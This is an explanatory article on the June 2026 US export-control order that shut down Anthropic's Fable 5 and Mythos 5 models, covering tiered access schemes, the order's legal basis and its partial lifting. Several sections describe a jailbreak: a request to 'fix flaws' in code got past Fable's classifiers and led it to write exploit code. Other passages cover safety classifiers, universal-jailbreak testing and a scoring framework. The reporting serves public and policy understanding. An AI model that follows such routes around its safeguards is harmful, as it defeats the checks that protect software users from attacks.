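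Chosen organizations still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which its announcement did not specify, before they could use the model. The company said that hundreds of thousands of organizations would probably need tools this powerful and that it planned further expansions in the United States and abroad.

### One model in two versions

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to existing users of Mythos Preview. The two versions differed only in their safeguards.

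Fable's classifiers, unlike those on Mythos Preview, affected the answers people got. When they detected a request involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told about the switch. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic set the classifiers to be overcautious, so a student with an innocent biology question would often get the weaker model.

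Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Glasswing partners could switch to it immediately, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic kept records of all Fable and Mythos use for 30 days to help it spot attacks spread over many requests.

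The arrangement depended on Fable's safeguards, since anyone who got past them could use many of the abilities Anthropic was reserving for its partners. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute had less time but made some progress toward one. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks entirely, but it hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people before they did much damage.

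A week before the release, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It had also told customers in late May to expect a general release within weeks. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the company finished or approved the safeguards in that last week.

Anthropic said it would keep adding Mythos 5 users "in consultation with the US government" and set up a program to let cybersecurity organizations apply. Dianne Penn, a product head at the company, told Axios that the program had no clear timeline (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

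### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI already had a program, Trusted Access for Cyber, that defenders could apply to. In April, the company released GPT-5.5 to the public with restrictions on cybersecurity requests, and loosened those restrictions for people it had vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains how the program's levels differ.

Suppose a security engineer wants code that exploits a publicly known flaw, to check that a patch works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a safer alternative, such as a tool that detects vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit and a test server to try it on, but declines to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group from May 7, will also attack a live website for authorized testing.

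| Version | Who could use it | Cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General public | A weaker model answers those that the classifiers catch |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Cybersecurity safeguards removed |
| GPT-5.5 | General public | Standard restrictions |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Most defensive work allowed |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, under stricter verification | Authorized attacks on live systems also allowed |

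OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less often than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. Mythos 5 similarly gave vetted users fewer restrictions on a model that the public could already use in a safer form.

Anthropic chose which organizations could use a model that was closed to almost everyone else, while OpenAI started with a public model and let defenders, including individuals, apply for fewer restrictions. OpenAI's approved users had to protect their accounts against phishing, and those with ordinary Trusted Access still could not get help with stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems. The Financial Times described GPT-5.5 as similar to Mythos in capability and said that OpenAI had given it to a larger group of trusted partners.

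Anthropic vetted organizations, while OpenAI looked at who its users were and what they wanted to do. Neither company described a citizenship test for users of these models, so a Korean engineer and an American colleague at the same approved company would presumably have had the same access.

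## The order of June 12, 2026 against foreign access

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Most early reports relied on Anthropic's summary of the letter, which leaves out a part that matters to Americans abroad. Bloomberg saw a copy a few days later and quoted the main clause in a story that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

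### What the letter required

Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models, including deemed exports and deemed reexports. The requirement applied "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." Anthropic would face criminal and civil penalties if it acted without a license. It could apply through the usual online portal of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or ending it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

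The letter, as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, specified "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model," both released on June 9. Some reports said only that the order covered "Mythos," which could also mean Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic's partners had been using since April. Anthropic said that access to all its other models would continue.

Reports also conflict on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while a Reuters story carried by iTnews described his warning about military-intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere. Both are right in a sense, because the warning repeats the legal test in section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but Lutnick did not say what about the models met it. He also cited a provision of the 2018 export-control statute that allows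 interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

Several news stories say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, a figure that comes from people close to the company. Officials gave that deadline by phone, before the letter. One of the people close to Anthropic said that officials asked the company in the first call to take Fable down within 90 minutes and gave no details, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A senior White House official gave a different account in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), saying that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours and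 turned to export controls only when that failed.

A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first asked to speak to Amodei around noon and reached him by phone within an hour and 15 minutes. If that was noon in Washington, at least four hours passed between the first call and the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Amodei took part in three calls. He asked for more time and information but didn't commit to withdrawing the model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

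The letter took effect immediately. Anthropic had both models offline by 10 p.m., according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

### Four users

The letter required Anthropic to have a license for any user who was outside the United States or was a "foreign person" anywhere. The EAR define a foreign person as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, with an exception for some refugees and people granted asylum. Companies incorporated abroad are also foreign persons.

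Suppose four people wanted to use Fable that evening. If remote use counts as an export, which a lawsuit filed on June 23 disputes, the letter applied to them as follows:

| User | Foreign person? | Outside the United States? | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer in Bengaluru | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same engineer, working in San Francisco on a visa | Yes | No | Yes, for a deemed export to India |
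| US citizen in Bengaluru | No | Yes | Yes, on the letter's wording |
| Canadian on Anthropic's staff in San Francisco, on a visa | Yes | No | Yes, for a deemed export to Canada |

The order also applied to US citizens abroad, which many accounts get wrong. The letter covered any destination worldwide. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one of the first reports, also described two groups, everyone outside the United States and foreign persons inside it. An American who flew to India would therefore have lost access to Fable until returning home. Anthropic's summary mentions only foreign nationals, so someone reading it would think that Americans could keep using Fable abroad.

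The opposite mistake is to treat every foreign citizen as a foreign person. If the engineer in San Francisco had a green card, which gives permanent residency, they would still be an Indian citizen but not a foreign person under the EAR. Anthropic could then have provided access in San Francisco without a license. It would have needed a license if the engineer were on an H-1B, a common work visa.

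The Canadian's case fits older export law best, at least if the job involves model weights. Customers see only the model's answers, but some Anthropic employees work directly with the weights, which is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. The 2025 rule on weights exempted regular employees like this one and listed Canada as a partner country, but Lutnick's letter did neither. Read literally, the letter barred a Canadian safety researcher from testing a repair to the flaw that officials wanted Anthropic to fix.

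### Why everyone lost access

All four users lost access that night, and so did Americans in the United States. Anthropic could have blocked most users in Bengaluru by their IP addresses, although people can disguise those, but this would not have blocked the engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic had no quick way to establish the citizenship or residency status of hundreds of millions of people, which it would have needed to keep serving Americans.

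Mythos 5 had far fewer users, all at vetted organizations. Those organizations could perhaps have barred their foreign employees from using it, but they would have needed time to identify them. Licenses would not have helped quickly either, since BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial.

There is good evidence that the administration wanted the shutdown. When Amodei realized what the letter meant, he called Lutnick that night and said, "This means we can't have the model out." Lutnick replied, "That's the point," according to a reporter's post, *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*. A US official gave a similar account of the call in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The two accounts may come from the same person, but they fit officials' requests throughout the afternoon that Anthropic withdraw the model from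 everyone.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued that the government used export controls to stop Fable's release altogether, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it off. Export controls let officials compel Anthropic to act that evening, and the administration had no obvious alternative. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up testing of frontier models before release, but the testing was voluntary, and Axios reported that the order explicitly avoided a licensing system.

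### The jailbreak that Amazon found

By most accounts, the administration's main concern was a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon found soon after Fable's release. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly reported the problem to the company, Herrera and Nolan write. Their sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a scheduled White House call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

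A person familiar with Amazon's side told Politico that the company was instead responding to a request for feedback. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. According to S&P Global, he said the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call."

Broadly, the researchers asked Fable to examine a body of code and fix its flaws, and the model's safeguards did not block the request. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

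Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and published the results on June 30. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and only led Fable to do routine defensive work.

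This is fairly strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, since a Chinese hacker locked out of Fable could have got them from Kimi. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced, because a model can find a flaw in code already chosen for it and still be much worse than Fable at searching unfamiliar programs. Anthropic also ran these comparisons itself, with a product and a planned stock market listing at stake, and its post does not give the number of attempts each model needed.

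Officials described a much more serious problem, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Such a workaround would have been close to a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic said no tester had found. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The officials gave no test results to support their claim, so outsiders can't tell whether the other companies had found something worse or had repeated what Amazon did.

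More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, backed Anthropic in an open letter on June 14. They wrote that other leading models had the same issue, Axios reported. Network defenders are good judges of whether a task is routine, though many of the signers also had an interest in getting a useful tool back.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Fable's safeguards work. Its classifiers block clearly dangerous tasks, ambiguous ones such as searching for vulnerabilities, and many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin." Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore get help only with requests in this margin, and Anthropic placed every Fable jailbreak reported by June 30 in that minor category. An official who had heard that the classifiers would keep the public away from Mythos's cyber abilities might have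 seen any bypass as a broken promise.

Nobody had an agreed way to settle the matter. Anthropic later proposed scoring a jailbreak on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn into an attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question and probably on the second. It might score higher on the fourth, because asking a model to fix code is an obvious thing to try. Both sides would have known from the framework which tests to run, though it would not have ended the dispute in June.

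### The fix and CAISI's assessment

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but the figure does not cover other techniques. The cases it misses matter because an attacker could try hundreds of times, though Anthropic said the information that gets through isn't detailed enough to help with an attack. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

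The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the safeguards that Fable had on June 12 and the new ones, and Anthropic reported that CAISI found them extraordinarily strong. But an anonymous US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Both accounts are secondhand, and they are compatible if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but still had a gap worth closing.

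### The South Korean telecom company

Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites a Washington Post report that the administration had considered export controls for several weeks. Herrera and Nolan, also citing the Post, write that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release.

The concern then was about who had Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations for early access, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions, the Post reported, was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. (These numbers don't match neatly with the 150 or so new partners that Anthropic announced on June 2.)

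Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a stronger accusation from the White House, which said the organization had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The White House also said it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls over those ties a couple of weeks before the letter. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked a global telecom company's access when the government asked, without any such threat.

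Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China." South Korea's other two big carriers also denied any involvement. The officials who made the accusation were anonymous, and the news reports give no evidence of the alleged ties. The suspicion could be based on anything from ownership to a supplier's equipment, and SK Telecom can hardly disprove it without knowing what it is based on.

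*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, based on one source, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had got into Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it got in. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

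The telecom story helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak can't. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable by design, and only vetted partners could use it. A hole in Fable's safeguards was therefore a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from those partners, and doubts about Anthropic's vetting would be a better one. Those doubts would also fit Lutnick's warning about foreign military intelligence. But by Anthropic's account, the telecom company had already lost its access, probably before Mythos 5 came out. It seems more likely that the episode made officials distrust Anthropic and think of export controls, and that Amazon's report then made them act.

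### The case for acting on incomplete evidence

The administration's best argument is that waiting for certainty was too risky. Anthropic itself had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards. If those safeguards had a serious weakness, attackers could use Fable to find new flaws in widely used software, and turning the model off later would not erase what they had learned. A shutdown would hurt customers, but the government could end it at any time. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks.

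Officials also had some reason to believe the warning. It came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that stood to lose money if the company did badly, and a White House official told Politico that they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA. Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. White House officials had also heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, so they were baffled when he would not take the model down over a known flaw.

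Amodei's response seems to have mattered almost as much as the flaw. One person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the main problem was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness," and that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. According to Tom's Hardware, White House adviser David Sacks wrote the next day that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that he had declined. People close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Another person close to the company told Politico only that the government had not objected.

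I think this justifies a short pause while the NSA and CAISI tested the technique, but not withholding the details from Anthropic, whose engineers had to write the fix. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 stayed online, if the worry was the kind of work Amazon's report described. Anthropic argued that a general standard of pulling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers, because none of them can prevent every jailbreak.

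The shutdown lasted beyond that first weekend. Senior Anthropic engineers reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, but Herrera and Nolan report that talks were at an impasse by Tuesday. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30. The official who spoke to Axios blamed the delay on Anthropic's first fixes. Transformer found it hard to tell safety concerns from hostility to a company that had been fighting the administration for months. Sacks denied any connection with those fights.

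The June 18 letter to Lutnick from the four House members, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked for the technical evaluations behind the order. It also asked whether Anthropic had first received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and whether other public models had the same capability. At the July hearing, Kessler said the government assesses frontier models independently. He expected more rules on their release, and said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June 2 executive order.

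## Whether the order was lawful

ECRA lets Commerce control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Whether the June 12 order was lawful depends mostly on whether using an AI model from abroad is one of these. When someone in Delhi asks Fable a question, only the answer leaves the United States. Lutnick's letter treated this as an export of the model.

No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Three days after it was issued, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the order had a plausible legal basis, but that it was "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as expanding laws on technology transfers to cover the "mere usage" of a model.

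### The argument that use is not an export

Since the model itself stays in the country, Commerce could argue that Anthropic "releases" the model's technology to the user in Delhi, but a release has to reveal technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that theoretical or potential access is not one, according to Harvard Law Review. Someone who chats with Fable learns very little about its weights.

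Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers for distillation. Anthropic has often warned that companies such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, but computers run object code, which people mostly can't read. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If giving someone a whole program in object code isn't a release, answering their questions shouldn't be one either. This argument helps a foreign engineer in San Francisco more than the user in Delhi, though, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export.

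BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing are more useful to the user in Delhi. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS did not treat foreign use of software on an American server as an export if the users could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology. An ordinary Fable subscriber seems to meet these conditions, unless the model's answers are themselves controlled technology.

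Advisory opinions are not binding law, and BIS can change its position. Courts normally expect an agency to acknowledge and explain such a change, especially when an industry has relied on the old position. BIS made this change in a private letter to one company.

A weaker argument relies on the exclusion for published software. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible, and anyone could subscribe to Fable before the order. But Anthropic had offered access to the model without publishing the model itself. A challenger who argues that users never received the software will struggle to also argue that Anthropic had published it. The exclusion fits Mythos 5 even less well, because only vetted organizations could use it.

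### The Remote Access Security Act

The House voted in January 2026 to give Commerce power over remote access, which would be odd if Commerce already had that power. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licenses for remote access and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

Besides requiring that the foreign person and the item be in different places, the bill has two main conditions:

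- **Someone knows or should know about the access.** Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) describes the standard as negligence or a higher level of knowledge that remote access is taking place.
- **The use is dangerous enough.** Officials would have to determine that it could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) quotes the text.

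As worded, the bill could cover both the user in Delhi and an Indian engineer on a visa in San Francisco, if the server is in Virginia. It would not cover an American visiting Delhi, whom the June letter did cover. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying the items, countries and users.

In December 2025, Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a narrower Senate version, S. 3519, which concerns access through cloud infrastructure. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate bill's definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow even for rented chips, so it might not cover a finished model. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Freshfields reported on July 30 that the legislation was still waiting for a Senate vote, and that Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill.

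Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS needed more authority. The bill's Senate sponsors said that ECRA "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). But courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, and lawmakers sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. This bill was also mainly about Chinese companies renting chips.

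BIS's November rule on rented computing power is better evidence. It requires a license for exporting or transferring the chips, not for the customer's remote use of them. BIS would hardly have needed this approach if it thought remote use was already an export. But the agency did not disavow the June letter in the rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also made "contestable assertions" there about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal.

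### The argument for Commerce

Commerce has a better case if it starts from the model's answers. The EAR define technology broadly, as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. Rozenshtein argues that this could include an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. The Commerce Control List even has an entry for technology used to develop "intrusion software," which includes many programs that break into computers. The entry has exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks.

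Consider three things the user in Delhi might ask for:

| Request | Is the answer likely to be controlled technology? |
|---|---|
| A poem about the monsoon | No |
| A patch for a known flaw in the user's own code | Probably not |
| Detailed instructions for building a new tool that breaks into computers undetected | Possibly |

Under this theory, Anthropic exports something when it sends the third answer, even if the weights stay in Virginia. BIS's cloud opinions don't rule this out, because they never allowed a company to send controlled technology to its users.

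But this only justifies controls on some answers. Rozenshtein writes that the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The factual dispute about Amazon's jailbreak is over whether they could. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter was about the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled items that the answers would help someone make. Anthropic also said that the flaws Fable had found were already public, and the EAR generally exclude published information.

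Commerce could also argue that the model itself is technology. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology lists "models" alongside things like blueprints and diagrams, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.

ECRA also lets BIS control some kinds of help that Americans give to foreign military-intelligence services, even when no item changes hands. BIS could probably use this power to stop Anthropic from knowingly serving a Chinese intelligence agency, but the power would not cover serving a bank in Delhi. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia also cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the June letter did not invoke.

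### One letter for every foreigner

Even if remote use is an export, Commerce needed authority to control all of it with a single letter. Section 744.22 of the EAR, the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited, lets BIS require a license for "specific" exports. BIS does not have to prove diversion, and the item does not have to be on the Commerce Control List.

BIS has normally used such letters more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes letters about chip exports to China that imposed license requirements for particular customers. The June letter covered every foreign person in every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on that basis "without precedent."

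The government could reply that Anthropic did not know who was behind each account. A Chinese intelligence officer could use a German company's account or disguise their location, so a ban limited to China might not have kept them out. This is a reasonable argument for covering more than one country, but it is less convincing as a reason to cover Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. An intelligence officer could also use an American's account, which the letter did not restrict.

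Lutnick's other authority was a provision of ECRA on emerging technologies. It allows interim controls and specifically mentions informing a person that they need a license, so Congress expected Commerce to use letters in some cases. But it applies to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment, and by Kessler's account the June letter went through no interagency review. Commerce did ask for comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018, but a request for comments does not identify a technology. This may be the most promising procedural objection to the order.

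Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead place models with certain capabilities in 0Y521, a temporary category for items it has not yet classified permanently. This option would be more public, since every developer would know which capabilities worried the government.

### Legion's lawsuit and the limits of judicial review

Anthropic never challenged the order in court. HSF Kramer thinks cooperating may have been faster than suing, and says Anthropic updated its privacy policy so it could collect citizenship data. The only known lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers.

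Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued the government on June 23 in federal district court in Washington, DC, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and to block its enforcement in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

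According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. That argument would not have been enough to win, because a letter under section 744.22 can cover unlisted items. Legion needed to show that access was not an export or that the letter was too broad.

The APA claim had a more basic problem, which was that ECRA exempts most of what Commerce does under it from the APA, including the APA's provisions on judicial review. People usually challenge an agency under the APA by arguing that its decision was arbitrary or that it skipped a required procedure. Even if Legion had a good argument that BIS ignored its own cloud opinions without explanation, it might have had no way to make that argument under the APA.

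In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers, but only by showing that it had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion. The textile company Changji Esquel had brought the case after Commerce put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor in China, and it lost its bid for an injunction. The district court hearing Legion's case would have had to follow the appeals court's decision.

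This standard weakens a challenge based on the meaning of "export." In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so a judge deciding the question independently might well reject Commerce's interpretation. But ECRA does not expressly forbid BIS to control remote access, so a judge applying this standard could find the interpretation unconvincing and still conclude that Commerce had not violated a clear limit.

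When the company Defense Distributed put files for 3D-printing gun parts on the internet, the State Department treated this as an export under the rules for weapons. The company argued that the department had no power to do this. It lost at the preliminary stage because it had not shown that the department lacked any "colorable basis" for its position, according to Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States*. That case was easier for the government in one respect, because foreigners could download the files themselves.

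### The free-speech argument

Constitutional claims are harder for Congress to keep out of court, and a challenger could rely on disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the government required a license to export it. When officials moved the encryption rules from the State Department to the Commerce Department, he extended his lawsuit to cover the new rules, as EFF's *Plaintiffs' First Supplemental Complaint* records.

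In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled 2 to 1 for Bernstein. It held that source code can be expression, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing system was a "prior restraint," a requirement to get permission before speaking. The court objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, that there was no firm deadline once a case reached the President, and that applicants could not get meaningful judicial review. These objections could all apply to a license for Fable.

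Bernstein's victory is a weak precedent, however. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules before the court decided the case. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. In 1996 a district judge in Washington, where Legion sued, upheld the government's restriction on exporting a disk of encryption code, even though people could freely export a book containing the same code.

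These cases also fit AI imperfectly. Model weights are billions of numbers that explain nothing to a human reader, so they are less like speech than Bernstein's program was. Fable's answers are ordinary text, which is more obviously expressive than code, but it is unclear whether machine-generated text is anyone's speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

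A challenger could avoid part of that problem by relying on the right to receive information, which the Supreme Court recognized in a 1965 case about foreign political mail. This argument would help an American in Delhi, and probably the Indian engineer in San Francisco, since foreigners living in the United States have free-speech rights too. It would do little for an Indian citizen in Delhi, because foreigners abroad generally can't claim those rights.

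The government would argue that the order restricted what the model could do, not the ideas it could express, and courts usually give the government more room to regulate function than ideas. That argument might justify limits on working attack code, but it is a poor defense of an order that also stopped foreigners from asking Fable about poetry or tax law.

Legion made a related argument based on IEEPA, which the President cannot use to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. The letter did not rely on IEEPA, and according to Harvard Law Review, the EAR contains no such limit. But ECRA prevents Commerce from controlling material that IEEPA protects. If Fable's answers are informational materials, Legion might have had the clear statutory limit it needed, although the protection has exceptions for some national-security controls.

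Anthropic could have made a different constitutional argument, that the government was punishing it for its views. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label on constitutional grounds, writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to retaliate. Her decision concerned a different agency and law. To use it against the June order, Anthropic would have had to show that Commerce was also retaliating, and Commerce could have pointed to Amazon's report as another explanation for the order.

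### What the courts left undecided

Legion dropped its lawsuit after Anthropic restored foreign access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. So by December 2026, the case had ended without a ruling on the order.

Continuing the case after the order ended would have been difficult for Legion, because courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to stop. They make an exception for disputes that end too quickly for a court to decide and are likely to happen again to the same party. The order lasted only 18 days, but Legion would also have had to show that it could reasonably expect another one.

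Commerce did not concede the legal point when it eased the restrictions. Its June 26 letter told Anthropic that a license "will no longer be required" for certain users, including for deemed exports, as Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports. That wording assumes that Anthropic had needed one. Another developer that receives such a letter would have no ruling on any of these questions:

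- Is it an export, or a release of technology, to let a foreign person use a model that stays on an American server?
- If some of a model's answers are controlled technology, can Commerce restrict the whole model?
- Can a letter about the risk from a few countries' intelligence services cover every foreign person in the world?
- Do ECRA's protection for informational materials and the First Amendment cover the answers?

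## Approval by named customer, June 26 to July 1, 2026

On June 26, two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again to a list of organizations. This time he wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer and a co-founder, who had been meeting with Lutnick and other senior officials. Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks, which helped reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

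On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. US officials were now deciding, customer by customer, who could use the newest models from both companies. The dispute had started over foreigners' access, but these decisions affected Americans too.

### The June 26 letter

Lutnick's main clause dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for three groups, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026):

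- the organizations named in Annex A, an attachment to the letter
- those organizations' foreign employees
- Anthropic's own foreign employees

Lutnick cleared the second group as well as the organizations, so a listed bank did not have to sort its staff by citizenship before anyone could log in. Under the new letter, a foreigner's access depended on their employer, and the quoted wording did not require anyone to vet foreign employees individually.

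However, the clause covered only employees. If a listed bank had paid the Indian company Infosys to maintain its software, Anthropic would probably still have needed a license to let the Infosys engineers use Mythos 5, because their employer was not listed.

Lutnick said that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks," meaning the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them, and that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. He did not describe the safeguards. They are unlikely to have included Anthropic's new classifier, which protected Fable, not Mythos 5, and the main safeguard may have been the list of approved customers itself.

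He also recorded one promise from Anthropic, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for both models.

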